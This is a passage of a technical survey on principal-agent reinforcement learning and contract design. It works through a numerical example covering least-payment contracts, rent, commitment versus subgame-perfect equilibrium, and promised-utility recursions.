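# Principal-agent reinforcement learning and payment design in sequential environments

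## The basic problem: paying for actions that cannot be seen

Principal-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how one party can steer another through a task of many steps using only promised payments. The principal wants the task done and receives its results. The agent, which may be a person or a computer program, chooses the actions and bears their cost. The principal cannot dictate the agent's actions and often cannot see them, so it ties the payments to something it can observe. A contract is a rule, fixed before the agent acts, that sets the payment for each observable outcome.

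The subject combines two older fields, contract theory and reinforcement learning. Contract theory, the part of economics that studies such arrangements, developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work in it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) argues that each field lacks something the other has. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that a designer can change an agent's rewards at will and at no cost, which is unrealistic when the agent belongs to somebody else. Contract theory accounts for the cost and the conflict of interest, but its methods are hard to apply to tasks with many steps.

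*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) starts with a website owner who hires a designer through an online platform for a flat fee. The owner benefits from the designer's work but cannot tell how much effort went into it. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action. It differs from hidden type, in which the principal does not know the agent's characteristics, such as ability. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds the case of a brand that uses an AI agent to write a marketing campaign. Language model providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token (a small unit of text), so the brand pays the same whether or not the campaign works.

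### One step

In the basic model, the agent picks one action *a* from a finite list. The action costs the agent c(a) and leads to outcome *o* with probability p(o | a). The principal values that outcome at r(o). Because the principal sees *o* but not *a*, it can only set a payment b(o) for each outcome in the contract. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with.

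The agent's expected gain is its expected payment minus c(a), and the principal's is the expected value of the outcome minus the same payment. The payment cancels when the two gains are added, so the total depends only on the action. A contract can therefore raise the total only by changing what the agent does, and its only other effect is to divide the total between them.

In a small example from Ivanov and colleagues, an agent can make an effort or shirk. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9 (about 1.556) to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. Without a contract, the agent shirks, and the principal's expected payoff is 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.156.

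Suppose the principal now promises a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. The agent's expected payoff is 0.9b − 0.8 if it makes an effort and 0.1b if it shirks. Effort is at least as good when 0.8b ≥ 0.8, so the smallest bonus that can induce effort is 1. With that bonus, the principal collects 14/9 and pays 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected profit is 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. The agent's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

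A contract is incentive compatible for an action if that action is the agent's best choice under it. At a bonus of 1, effort and shirking both yield the agent 0.1, and economists conventionally assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The assumption is fairly harmless, because a bonus of 1.001 would make the agent strictly prefer effort at almost no extra cost. A looser notion is often useful in computation. An action is approximately incentive compatible if the agent loses at most a small amount ε by taking it instead of its best action. With a bonus of 0.95, for example, effort yields 0.055 and shirking yields 0.095, so effort is approximately incentive compatible only if ε is at least 0.04.

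### The linear program

With more actions and outcomes the principal can no longer solve the problem by inspection, but it can take the actions one at a time. For each action *a* it looks for the least-payment contract, the cheapest contract under which *a* is the agent's best choice:

> minimise Σₒ p(o | a) b(o)
>
> subject to Σₒ p(o | a) b(o) − c(a) ≥ Σₒ p(o | a′) b(o) − c(a′) for every other action a′,
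>
> and b(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o.

The unknown payments b(o) enter every line only through sums with known weights, so this is a linear program, which standard methods can solve quickly. The principal solves one program per action, subtracts each least payment from the action's expected value, and picks the action with the largest difference. In the example, the difference is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 for effort and 0.156 − 0 = 0.156 for shirking, so the principal picks effort. Dütting and colleagues credit the characterisation behind this procedure to a 1983 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

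The number of steps the standard methods take grows with the number of digits in the input, as well as with the number of actions and outcomes. Whether an optimal contract could be computed without that dependence on digits was an open question until OpenAI announced a solution for linear programs in general. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts this among the two big open problems in optimization. Computing an optimal contract takes only one linear program per action, so the result also applies to contracts.

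For some actions, the program has no solution. This happens exactly when the agent could choose randomly among other actions and produce the same probability of every outcome at a lower average cost. Any payments based on outcomes would then have the same expected value for the mixture as for the intended action, so the agent would always prefer the mixture, however large the bonuses.

### Participation, limited liability and rent

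The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much from accepting the contract as from refusing it. The program above does not list this constraint separately because non-negative payments already guarantee it when refusing is worth zero and the agent has an action that costs it nothing. In the example, the bonus would stay the same even if refusing were worth 0.1.

Limited liability is the rule that payments go only from principal to agent. Under this rule, the principal has to pay the agent 0.1 more than it needs to cover its costs and match its outside option, a gain that economists call rent. The rent arises because a shirking agent still succeeds one time in ten and collects the bonus when it does, so the principal has to make effort worth at least as much to the agent as shirking.

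The required bonus depends on how much the outcome reveals about the agent's action. With two outcomes and two actions, one of them free, the smallest bonus that induces effort is the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success, here 0.8 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1. If shirking succeeded half the time, the bonus would have to be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which is more than a success is worth to the principal. The principal would then do better to pay nothing and accept shirking.

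If the agent could also pay the principal, the principal would lose nothing by being unable to see effort. The principal could sell the agent the project for 0.6, which is what effort yields on average after its cost (1.4 − 0.8). The agent would then keep the 14/9 when the project succeeds, so it would weigh the cost of effort against the whole benefit and choose to work. It would break even on average, and the principal would have its 0.6 whatever happens. A bonus of 0.9 for success and a fine of 0.1 for failure would be a much milder arrangement with the same effect. Effort would then earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 on average, exactly its cost, while shirking would earn zero.

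An outright sale to the agent works only if the agent has the money and does not mind the risk. Economic models therefore rule it out by assuming either that the agent is risk-averse, so the principal must compensate it for uncertain pay, or that the agent is risk-neutral but payments cannot be negative. Most of the computational work makes the second assumption.

Rent is a transfer from the principal to the agent, but it reduces their combined payoff when the principal decides that effort is not worth the rent. Suppose success is worth *v* instead of 14/9. Effort raises the expected value by 0.8v and costs 0.8, so it benefits the two parties together whenever *v* exceeds 1. The principal, however, must pay 0.9 for it and will do so only when *v* is at least 1.125. Between those two values, the agent shirks even though effort would more than cover its cost. Just below 1.125, the combined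 payoff is about 0.11, compared with 0.21 if the agent made the effort.

That is close to the worst case for two actions. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa compare the best achievable total with the total that results when the principal pursues its own interest. They prove that the ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels in the worst case. Their proof assumes that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of costlier effort, which holds trivially in the example. The result does not estimate the ratio in typical cases.

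### Simple and optimal contracts

With two outcomes, a bonus for success amounts to a share of the proceeds: a bonus of 1 is 9/14 of what success is worth. With three outcomes, the best contract may look quite different. Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction gives an example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. One action is free and always produces 0. A second costs 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal odds, and a third costs 2 and produces 7 five times out of six and otherwise 1. The best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. The agent then chooses the third action and the principal nets 3.5, while no fixed share nets the principal more than 3. The contract pays only for the top outcome because that outcome is the best evidence that the agent took the third action rather than the second.

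A contract that pays for evidence of effort may pay the agent less for a better result, if that result is weaker evidence of effort, and a small error in the probabilities can change the contract considerably. A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the result's value, is cruder but easier to justify. When the agent has *n* actions, the optimal contract earns the principal at most *n* times as much profit as the best linear contract, and some cases come arbitrarily close to this factor. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract is the best choice for a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest guaranteed profit.

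### Markov decision processes

So far the agent has acted only once. The usual model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state *s*, a description of the current situation. The decision-maker takes an action *a* and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. The number of steps is the horizon. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

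A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and time step, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on how the current state was reached. A single decision-maker in an MDP always has a Markov policy that is among the best.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the total reward that the decision-maker can expect from state *s* onward if it follows that policy. The Q-function adds one degree of freedom. Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action *a* in state *s* now, whatever the policy recommends, and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy the two are linked by the Bellman equation:

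> Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Suppose a driver stands at a junction and counts each minute on the road as −1. One road takes 10 minutes and ends 30 minutes from home; the other takes 15 minutes and ends 20 minutes from home. Without discounting, their Q-values are −40 and −35, so the second road is better even though it takes longer at first. When the horizon is finite, the equation can be solved by backward induction, which starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards. When the odds are unknown, a program can instead estimate the Q-function from experience, as the Q-learning algorithm does.

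### Two parties in one process

Ivanov and colleagues mention the case of a navigation app whose operator wants drivers to try new roads. The operator gains information that helps other users, but the driver loses time. The operator cannot choose the driver's route, but it can offer a payment for taking a new road. Each road also determines which junction the driver reaches next, and therefore which offers come later. A driver who looks ahead will take those later offers into account.

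In a principal-agent MDP, the principal offers a contract and the agent acts at each step. In the version by Ivanov and colleagues, a step runs as follows.

1. Both parties see the state *s*, and the principal offers a contract *b* with a non-negative payment for each outcome.
2. The agent sees the contract and takes an action *a*, which the principal does not observe.
3. An outcome *o* occurs, with odds that depend on *s* and *a*. The agent receives r(s, a) + b(o), where r(s, a) is usually negative because it stands for the cost of the action. The principal receives its own reward for the outcome, minus b(o).
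4. The process moves to a new state, with odds that depend on *s* and *o*.

The principal's policy assigns a contract to each state, and the agent's policy assigns an action to each combination of state and contract. If one policy is held fixed, the other party faces an ordinary MDP. For the agent, future contracts are then part of the environment. For the principal, the contracts are the actions, and the agent's reactions to them help determine the next state.

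The least-payment contract carries over, except that the agent now compares actions by the payment plus the future gain it expects, minus the cost. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out this change for a closely related model. In the running example, the agent exerts effort if the bonus, plus whatever success adds to its future compared with failure, is at least 1. If success leads to a state that the agent values 0.3 more than the state after failure, a bonus of 0.7 is enough. If it leads to a state worth 0.3 less, the principal must pay 1.3. Rent at one step therefore changes the payment needed to induce effort at earlier steps, and a far-sighted agent may accept a loss now to reach a state where the rent is higher. Given the contracts for later steps, the principal still solves only one linear program for each state and action.

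Researchers have built several versions of the model, and results for one do not always hold for another. The largest difference is whether the principal sees the actions. If it does, it can pay for effort directly. In the running example, a payment of 0.8 is then enough to induce effort, and the agent no longer earns a rent. The navigation app is plausibly in this position, since it can follow the car. Wu and colleagues study an intermediate case in which the principal learns the action only after it has paid. Their example is a content platform that surveys its creators on the time they spent, when the answers no longer affect anyone's pay. Learning the action this late does not change incentives at that step, but it helps a principal that is still learning how the agent behaves.

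In Ivanov and colleagues' model, the principal pays for an outcome that influences the next state, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model, the payment depends on the next state itself. The difference is mostly one of notation, because a state can include a record of the last outcome. However, the principal's reward must carry no information about the action beyond what the next state reveals, or the principal could use it to detect shirking. Both models assume that the principal and the agent see the full state. According to Wu and colleagues, planning becomes intractable if either sees only part of it.

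An agent may decide whether to participate once or repeatedly. Wu and colleagues give the agent an idle action with no cost and no reward, so it never has a reason to refuse. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), several agents work for one principal under linear contracts, and each may reject its contract in any state. An agent accepts only if at least one of its actions has a non-negative expected return under the contract.

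In all of these versions, the principal weighs the cost of each payment against the value of the result. In others, the principal has a fixed budget of bonuses and gains nothing by leaving part of it unspent.

The last difference is whether the principal can commit to later contracts. In a single step this question hardly arises, because the principal fixes the contract before the agent acts and then pays what it promised. Over several steps, the agent's current effort depends on the contracts it expects later, but the principal may prefer to offer different ones when the time comes. Even in a two-step version of the running example, a principal that can commit to later contracts earns more than one that cannot.

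## Commitment and its absence: three meanings of an optimal contract

For a task of many steps, "the optimal contract" can mean three things, depending on whether the principal can commit to later contracts and how much of the past those contracts may use. These meanings already differ when the agent in the running example performs its task twice. Each step has the same costs, odds and value of a success as before, and neither party discounts the future.

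### The task performed twice

Suppose the principal cannot commit in advance. At the second step, it faces the same problem as in the one-step case and offers a bonus of 1, which gives it 0.5 and leaves the agent a rent of 0.1. It makes this offer whether or not the first attempt succeeded, so the agent's effort at the first step does not affect its later income, and the first-step bonus must also be 1. Over both steps, the principal's expected payoff is 1.0 and the agent's is 0.2.

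Now suppose the principal can announce both contracts at the start and is certain to keep to them. It announces a second bonus of 1 if the first attempt succeeds, and no second bonus if it fails. A first success now brings the agent the second step's rent of 0.1, so a first bonus of 0.9 is enough to induce effort. After a first failure the agent shirks, and the principal expects only 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.156, from the second step. Its total is

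> 0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9 + 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.156 ≈ 1.056.

The agent expects 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1) − 0.8 = 0.1, half its earlier rent. No other plan earns the principal more in this example, because the principal must also add to the reward for success whatever it grants the agent after a failure.

Ivanov and colleagues work through this example in an appendix and get 1.04 instead of 1.056, because they count the second step after a failure as worth nothing to the principal. But an agent that shirks still succeeds one time in ten. The correction makes the threat slightly more profitable but doesn't change their conclusion.

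The principal's extra profit comes entirely out of the agent's share. Even an agent that works hard fails one time in ten, and the principal then gives up a second effort that would have been worth its cost. The combined payoff therefore drops from 1.2 to about 1.156, with the agent losing 0.1 and the principal gaining 0.056.

### Three solution concepts

The plan that yields 1.0 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each party acts optimally from every state onward, including states that neither expects to reach. The principal still honours each step's contract but cannot commit in advance to the next one. Ivanov and colleagues show that such an equilibrium always exists and is essentially unique when the number of steps is finite. Neither party's plan needs to track earlier steps, because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the parties reached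 it.

In a commitment solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium, the principal announces its whole plan before the agent acts, and chooses the plan that is best for it given the agent's best response. The plan may include contracts the principal would rather change later. The best Markov commitment is the best plan among Markov policies, and the best history-dependent commitment is the best among history-dependent policies. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) defines the history as the states reached, the contracts offered and the actions the principal recommended. The history excludes the actions the agent took because the principal never sees them.

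A Markov commitment can include the threat in the example only if success and failure lead to different states. They do in Ivanov and colleagues' version, so the principal can attach a bonus of 1 to one state and nothing to the other. If both outcomes lead to the same state, a Markov policy must offer the same second contract after either. The agent then has nothing to lose by failing, and the principal is back at 1.0. A history-dependent commitment can still offer different second contracts after success and failure.

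| Principal's payoff, with the agent's in brackets | Outcomes lead to different states | Outcomes lead to the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | 1.000 (0.2) | 1.000 (0.2) |
| Best Markov commitment | 1.056 (0.1) | 1.000 (0.2) |
| Best history-dependent commitment | 1.056 (0.1) | 1.056 (0.1) |

The principal's payoff cannot fall from one row to the next, because a principal who can commit could commit to the equilibrium contracts, and every Markov policy is a history-dependent policy that does not depend on the past.

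Bollini and colleagues prove by example that a history-dependent commitment can earn the principal more than a Markov one. At the start, the agent can take an action that costs it 1/4 and earns the principal 1, or a free action that earns nothing. The two actions lead to different states, but both paths then meet in a single state, where the agent chooses again. The principal's best contract there pays 3/4 for an action that costs the agent 1/2, so the agent collects a rent of 1/4 and the principal keeps 5/4. Under a Markov policy, the agent receives that rent whichever action it took first, so the principal must pay another 1/4 to induce the costly action at the start and earns 3/4 + 5/4 = 2 in total. Under a history-dependent policy, the principal pays nothing at the start and offers the later contract only if the agent took the costly action. The later rent exactly covers the early cost,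 and the principal earns 9/4. The principal can infer the agent's first action with certainty from the path, so it never punishes an agent that complies, whereas in the running example one in ten complying agents is punished.

In both examples, the agent's later rent depends on its earlier behaviour. Without a rent, the principal has nothing to threaten to withhold. This is why the distinction disappears when the principal can see the agent's actions. Ivanov and colleagues show that the subgame-perfect equilibrium is then also a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey that compares mechanism design with a parallel theory of incentives in organisations, similarly reports that, under certain conditions, history-dependent incentives serve the principal equally well with and without commitment. These schemes reimburse the agent's costs when it fulfils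 an assigned plan, so they also require that the principal can check what the agent did.

Whether a policy is Markov or history-dependent depends partly on how the modeller defines the states. Adding a record of the first outcome to the state would turn the right-hand column of the table into the left-hand one. But over many steps, keeping a full record makes the number of states grow exponentially. Promised utility, an idea from economics, replaces the record with a single number. Bollini and colleagues use it to compute a nearly optimal history-dependent policy efficiently, although they prove that even approximating the best Markov commitment is NP-hard. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) also seek the best history-dependent commitment, in a model where each party observes things that the other cannot.

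### Working backwards from the last step

A principal could in theory find its best contracts by listing every policy the agent might follow, working out the cheapest way to induce each one, and comparing the profits. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, so this is feasible only for tiny problems. Wu and colleagues avoid listing the policies by using a dynamic program, a form of backward induction.

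For each state s, the method keeps V(s), the principal's expected total from that state onward, and U(s), the agent's. Both are zero once the task is over. Let b(s′) be the payment if the next state is s′, c(s, a) the agent's cost of taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) the principal's expected reward from that action. Given the values for the following step, the principal does three things in each state s.

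1. For each action *a*, it finds the least-payment contract, taking into account what the agent expects afterwards:

> minimise Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′)
>
> subject to Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [b(s′) + U(s′)] − c(s, a) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a′) [b(s′) + U(s′)] − c(s, a′) for every other action a′,
>
> and b(s′) ≥ 0 for every next state s′.

2. It computes what the action is worth to it under that contract, and picks the action with the highest value:

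> Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − b(s′)].

3. It records the values that result from the chosen action a* and its contract b*, and moves back one step:

> V(s) = Q(s, a*) and U(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a*) [b*(s′) + U(s′)] − c(s, a*).

Unlike an ordinary Bellman equation, which tracks one party's value, this one tracks both the principal's and the agent's, because the agent's expectations determine how much the principal must pay. The computing time still grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

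In the running example, effort at the last step is worth 0.5 to the principal and shirking is worth 0.156, so the principal chooses effort in every state, with V = 0.5 and U = 0.1. One step earlier, the agent expects the same 0.1 after success and after failure, so the least-payment contract again has a bonus of 1. Effort is then worth 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.0 to the principal, and shirking is worth 0.156 + 0.5 = 0.656. The method returns 1.0 for the principal and 0.2 for the agent.

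### Which problem the dynamic program solves

Published accounts differ on what this method finds. Wu and colleagues present it as solving a commitment problem, in which the principal first commits to a contract for every state and time step, and the agent then chooses its best policy in response. They define the optimal contract policy as the one that earns the principal the most under these rules, which is the best Markov commitment. Bollini and colleagues, however, write that Wu and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept that rules out threats.

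When success and failure lead to different states, the two-step example shows that Wu and colleagues' dynamic program does not solve the commitment problem they state. Bonuses of 0.9 at the start, 1 after a success and 0 after a failure form a Markov policy with non-negative payments, so their definition allows it. The agent's best response is to make an effort at the start, and the principal earns 1.056, but the dynamic program returns 1.0. Bollini and colleagues are therefore right about what it computes.

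The proof mistakenly uses an argument that would be sound for a single decision-maker. Wu and colleagues find the principal's best contract for every state at the last step, then hold those contracts fixed while they optimise the step before. But the best overall plan may include a later contract that is bad for the principal on its own. In the example, the principal chooses effort over shirking in the failure state because 0.5 exceeds 0.156, before considering the effect on the first bonus.

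In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also give a backward calculation that finds the cheapest contracts for inducing any given agent policy. For an agent that works at the start, works again after a success and shirks after a failure, it yields bonuses of 0.9, 1 and 0, and a payoff of 1.056. The example has three decision points with two actions each, so there are eight policies, and comparing them reveals the better plan that the dynamic program discards.

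Wu and colleagues also say that early commitment loses no generality, because a principal that moves first can predict the agent's response and plan its own next move. This describes an equilibrium without commitment. A principal that can commit can also plan a move that it will not want to make when the time comes.

No later version resolves the conflict. Wu and colleagues last revised their paper on 2 July 2024, one day after first posting it and more than three months before Bollini and colleagues' paper appeared, and Wu's page at NYU Shanghai lists it as a working paper. The dynamic program still finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium correctly and quickly. The confusion matters mainly for learning. A learner that settles on the equilibrium contracts falls about 0.056 short of the best commitment each time it repeats the example, so its regret stays small only when measured against the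 equilibrium.

### Threats, promises and renegotiation

The appropriate concept depends on whether the agent has reason to believe the principal. Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect equilibrium because it excludes non-credible threats. Once the first attempt has failed, carrying out the threat leaves the principal with 0.156 and the agent with nothing. A new bonus of 1 would give the principal 0.5 and the agent 0.1, so both would prefer to replace the old contract.

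An agent that foresees this renegotiation will not work for a first bonus of 0.9. It expects a rent of 0.1 at the second step whatever happens, so it would get 0.11 in total from working at the first step and 0.19 from shirking. It therefore shirks, and the principal ends up with about 0.566. Because the agent does not believe the threat, the principal does much worse than if it had made none.

Ivanov and colleagues add that the agent's mistakes hurt the principal more under a threat. If the agent shirks at the first step by accident, the principal's expected total is 0.556 under the equilibrium contracts but only 0.256 under the threat, which the principal will probably have to carry out. If the agent slips this way more than about 16% of the time, the principal does better without the threat. This matters a lot when the agent is a program that is still learning, because it makes errors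 and also tries bad actions on purpose. Citing Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Ivanov and colleagues also note that a principal learning a commitment solution must watch the agent adapt over long stretches before it finds out how good its plan was.

People make contracts to bind themselves, which is the case for commitment, and this case is strongest for promises. Suppose a success is worth 1.1 instead of 14/9. Effort is then worth more than it costs, but in a single step the principal would earn 0.09 by inducing it and 0.11 by paying nothing. Without commitment, the agent shirks in both steps, the principal expects 0.22 and the agent gets nothing. With the same three bonuses as before (0.9 at the start, 1 after a success, 0 after a failure), the principal expects 0.272 and the agent 0.1, so both gain. Unlike before, the principal does not want to soften the punishment, because after a failure it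 prefers to pay nothing anyway. It is instead tempted to withhold the second bonus after a success, but the agent would object, and a court can hold the principal to its word. After either outcome, there is no change to the contract that both parties would welcome.

A court helps less when success is worth 14/9, because it can enforce a contract against a party that wants to break it but will not normally stop two willing parties from replacing it. The threat to withhold a bonus is credible only if something prevents the principal from paying one later. A program that executes payments automatically can do this if it controls every payment the agent could receive. If the principal can still pay through another channel, the program guarantees that promised bonuses are paid, but not that the principal will withhold a bonus as threatened.

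Commitment is easiest to justify where the contract is part of the environment. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) let reinforcement learning agents make formal contracts with one another to overcome conflicts of interest. As Ivanov and colleagues describe this line of work, one agent proposes a redistribution of rewards under conditions set in advance, and the others vote on it before the episode begins. If they accept, the episode runs with the changed rewards, and nobody can renegotiate halfway through.

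Repeated interaction may also replace a binding promise. A platform that deals with thousands of workers has a reason to carry out an unprofitable threat against one of them if the others are watching. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) studies a principal that cannot commit and repeatedly faces the same agent, which learns from experience how to respond. The paper reduces this situation to a single round in which the principal is committed and the agent's response is only approximately optimal. Its rounds are separate, however. In a task with many steps, the agent would have to learn what happens after a failure, and an agent that mostly succeeds has few chances to learn this.

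## Promised utility: how economists made long contracts tractable

A ten-step contract with two possible outcomes at each step can contain 2,046 different payments, one for every sequence of results the principal may have seen. In the 1980s, economists found that a single number can replace the sequence. This number, called promised utility, is the total future gain that the principal has committed to give the agent.

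### Why the best contract depends on past results

In the running example, the reason is the second step's rent of 0.1, which the principal can offer as a reward for a first success. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, by Ohlendorf and Schmitz, covers the general case with two periods, a risk-neutral principal, and a risk-neutral agent without wealth. In that model, the principal induces more effort in the second period after a success than after a failure.

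Ohlendorf and Schmitz also find that a project can be "too good" to be financed if the parties are free to renegotiate. In the running example, if success is worth 1.13, the principal wants a second effort even after a failure. It therefore cannot credibly threaten to withhold the second bonus, and it earns 2 × 0.9 × (1.13 − 1) = 0.234. If success is worth only 1.12, the principal earns more after a failure by paying nothing (0.112) than by paying the bonus (0.108), so the threat is credible and it earns about 0.306 overall. If the project costs 0.27 to set up, only the less valuable version is worth starting.

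Even without limited liability, the principal has another reason to base pay on past results if the agent is risk-averse. Such an agent values extra money less the more it has, so the principal does better to spread the reward for a first success over both steps than to pay it all at once. In *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985), William Rogerson worked out the best way to spread it.

Let wᵢ be the pay after first outcome *i*, and wᵢⱼ the pay at the second step if outcome *j* follows. The agent gets utility u(w) from pay w, effort reduces its utility by a separate amount, and neither party discounts. Suppose the principal changes the contract for one first outcome *i*, lowering the agent's utility from pay by a small δ at the first step and raising it by δ at the second step, whatever the second outcome. The agent's total utility after outcome *i* stays the same, so its incentive to work at the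 first step does too. Its incentive to work at the second step also stays the same, because its utility there rises equally for every second outcome.

The only thing that changes is the principal's bill. One unit of utility costs 1/u′(w) in money when the agent already has pay *w*, where u′ is the marginal utility of money. The principal thus saves δ/u′(wᵢ) at the first step and expects to spend δ Σⱼ pⱼ/u′(wᵢⱼ) more at the second, where pⱼ is the probability of outcome *j*. If the contract is optimal, neither this change nor its reverse can save money, so

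> 1/u′(wᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼ / u′(wᵢⱼ).

In words, the cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility must be the same now as it will be on average at the next step.

This case keeps the odds and effort costs of the running example, but sets u(w) = √w and gives the agent an outside option worth 1.4 over both steps. The principal wants effort throughout. As before, success must bring the agent one more unit of utility than failure. With this utility function, Rogerson's condition requires the average utility from pay at the second step to equal the utility from pay at the first. The principal therefore gives half of the reward for a first success immediately and half later.

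| First result | First payment | Second payment after success | Second payment after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2.40 | 2.72 | 0.42 |
| Failure | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0.02 |

The principal expects to pay 4.635 in total. Two separate one-step contracts, each paying 2.56 for success and 0.36 for failure, would cost 4.68. The saving is only about 1%, but a longer task would give the principal more steps over which to spread each reward.

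The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* draw two consequences from the condition. One is that second-step pay must depend on the first result. Otherwise the right-hand side would be the same for every *i*, so first-step pay would be the same after every outcome and the agent would have no reason to work. The other is that the agent would like to save. After a first failure in the table, a little extra money is worth 0.48 per unit to the agent now and 0.72 on average at the second step. The principal has to prevent such saving because an agent with savings is less afraid of the next failure.

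The agent in the running example is risk-neutral, so u′ is always 1 and Rogerson's condition holds automatically. The condition therefore doesn't restrict when the principal pays, and the contract depends on the past only because of the rent.

### One number in place of a history

Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, extended the analysis to an infinite series of steps. They showed that the principal can base the whole contract on the agent's promised utility *w* at the start of each step. Given *w*, the contract specifies a recommended action *a* and, for each outcome *o*, a payment b(o) and a new promise w′(o). The new promise becomes *w* in the next step, where the same rules apply.

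When the agent decides how hard to work today, it cares about later contracts only through the total utility it expects from them. The principal could replace everything that follows a given history with any other arrangement that gives the agent the same total, and today's incentives would not change, so it should pick the most profitable one. Two histories that leave the agent with the same promised utility can therefore be followed by the same contract. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) repeats this argument for the continuous case.

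Let V(w) be the most the principal can earn while giving the agent exactly *w*. With a common discount factor γ, the recursion of Spear and Srivastava is

> V(w) = max Σₒ p(o | a) [r(o) − b(o) + γ V(w′(o))]
>
> subject to Σₒ p(o | a) [u(b(o)) + γ w′(o)] − c(a) = w,
>
> and Σₒ p(o | a) [u(b(o)) + γ w′(o)] − c(a) ≥ Σₒ p(o | a′) [u(b(o)) + γ w′(o)] − c(a′) for every other action a′.

The first line adds up the value of the outcome, the payment and whatever the principal can still earn once it owes w′(o). The second line is the promise-keeping constraint, which requires today's pay plus tomorrow's promise, minus the cost of effort, to equal what the principal owed at the start. Without it, the principal could raise its profit at every step by breaking its earlier promises. The third line is the incentive constraint from the one-step problem, except that the agent now counts the new promise as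 part of its reward.

The promised-utility method takes the agent's expected gain as an input, whereas the dynamic program in the previous section derived it from the principal's choices. The principal calculates its best profit for every amount it might owe the agent, then chooses how much to owe. In an MDP, it must do this for every pair of a state and a promise, which raises further computational problems.

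The principal can reward a result with pay now or a promise of future utility, so at the optimum the two must cost the same at the margin. Spear and Srivastava express this as V′(w′(o)) = −1/u′(b(o)). The left-hand side is the change in the principal's profit from promising one more unit of utility, and the right-hand side is the change from paying for that unit at once. Rogerson's condition follows, because V′ at the start of a step also equals minus the average of 1/u′ over that step's payments. If better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort, both the payment and the new promise rise with the outcome. The new promise is then higher than the old one when output is above a critical level, and lower when output is below it.

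The method works only if the past affects each step solely through the utility promised to the agent. It fails if the agent has secret savings, as Sannikov points out, because two agents with the same promised utility but different savings would respond differently to the same contract.

### The running example in promised utilities

At the last step of the running example, the agent makes an effort only if its expected gain is at least 0.1. If the principal owes it less, the agent shirks and the principal pays what it owes as a gift. If the principal owes 0.1 or more, it can induce effort, which yields 0.6 for the two parties to divide. Its best profit is therefore

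> V₂(w) = 0.156 − w if w is below 0.1, and V₂(w) = 0.6 − w if w is 0.1 or more.

The function jumps from about 0.056 to its maximum of 0.5 at w = 0.1. A principal that cannot commit always chooses w = 0.1.

A principal that can commit chooses a promise for each result in advance. Write b_S and w_S for the bonus and promise after a success, and b_F and w_F for those after a failure. To induce effort at the first step, the principal must solve

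> maximise 0.9 [14/9 − b_S + V₂(w_S)] + 0.1 [V₂(w_F) − b_F]
>
> subject to (b_S + w_S) − (b_F + w_F) ≥ 1.

After a success, promising 0.1 lets the principal keep the second effort and cut the first bonus to 0.9. After a failure, it must choose between promising 0 and 0.1. Promising 0.1 would raise its second-step profit by 0.344, but failure occurs only one time in ten, so the expected gain is 0.034. The principal would also have to raise the reward for success by 0.1 to keep it 1 above the reward for failure. It would pay this increase nine times in ten, at an expected cost of 0.09. It therefore promises nothing after a failure and avoids a net loss of 0.056, which equals the advantage of commitment in the previous section.

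The calculation is the same whether or not success and failure lead to different states, because the promise itself distinguishes them.

### Lotteries and multipliers

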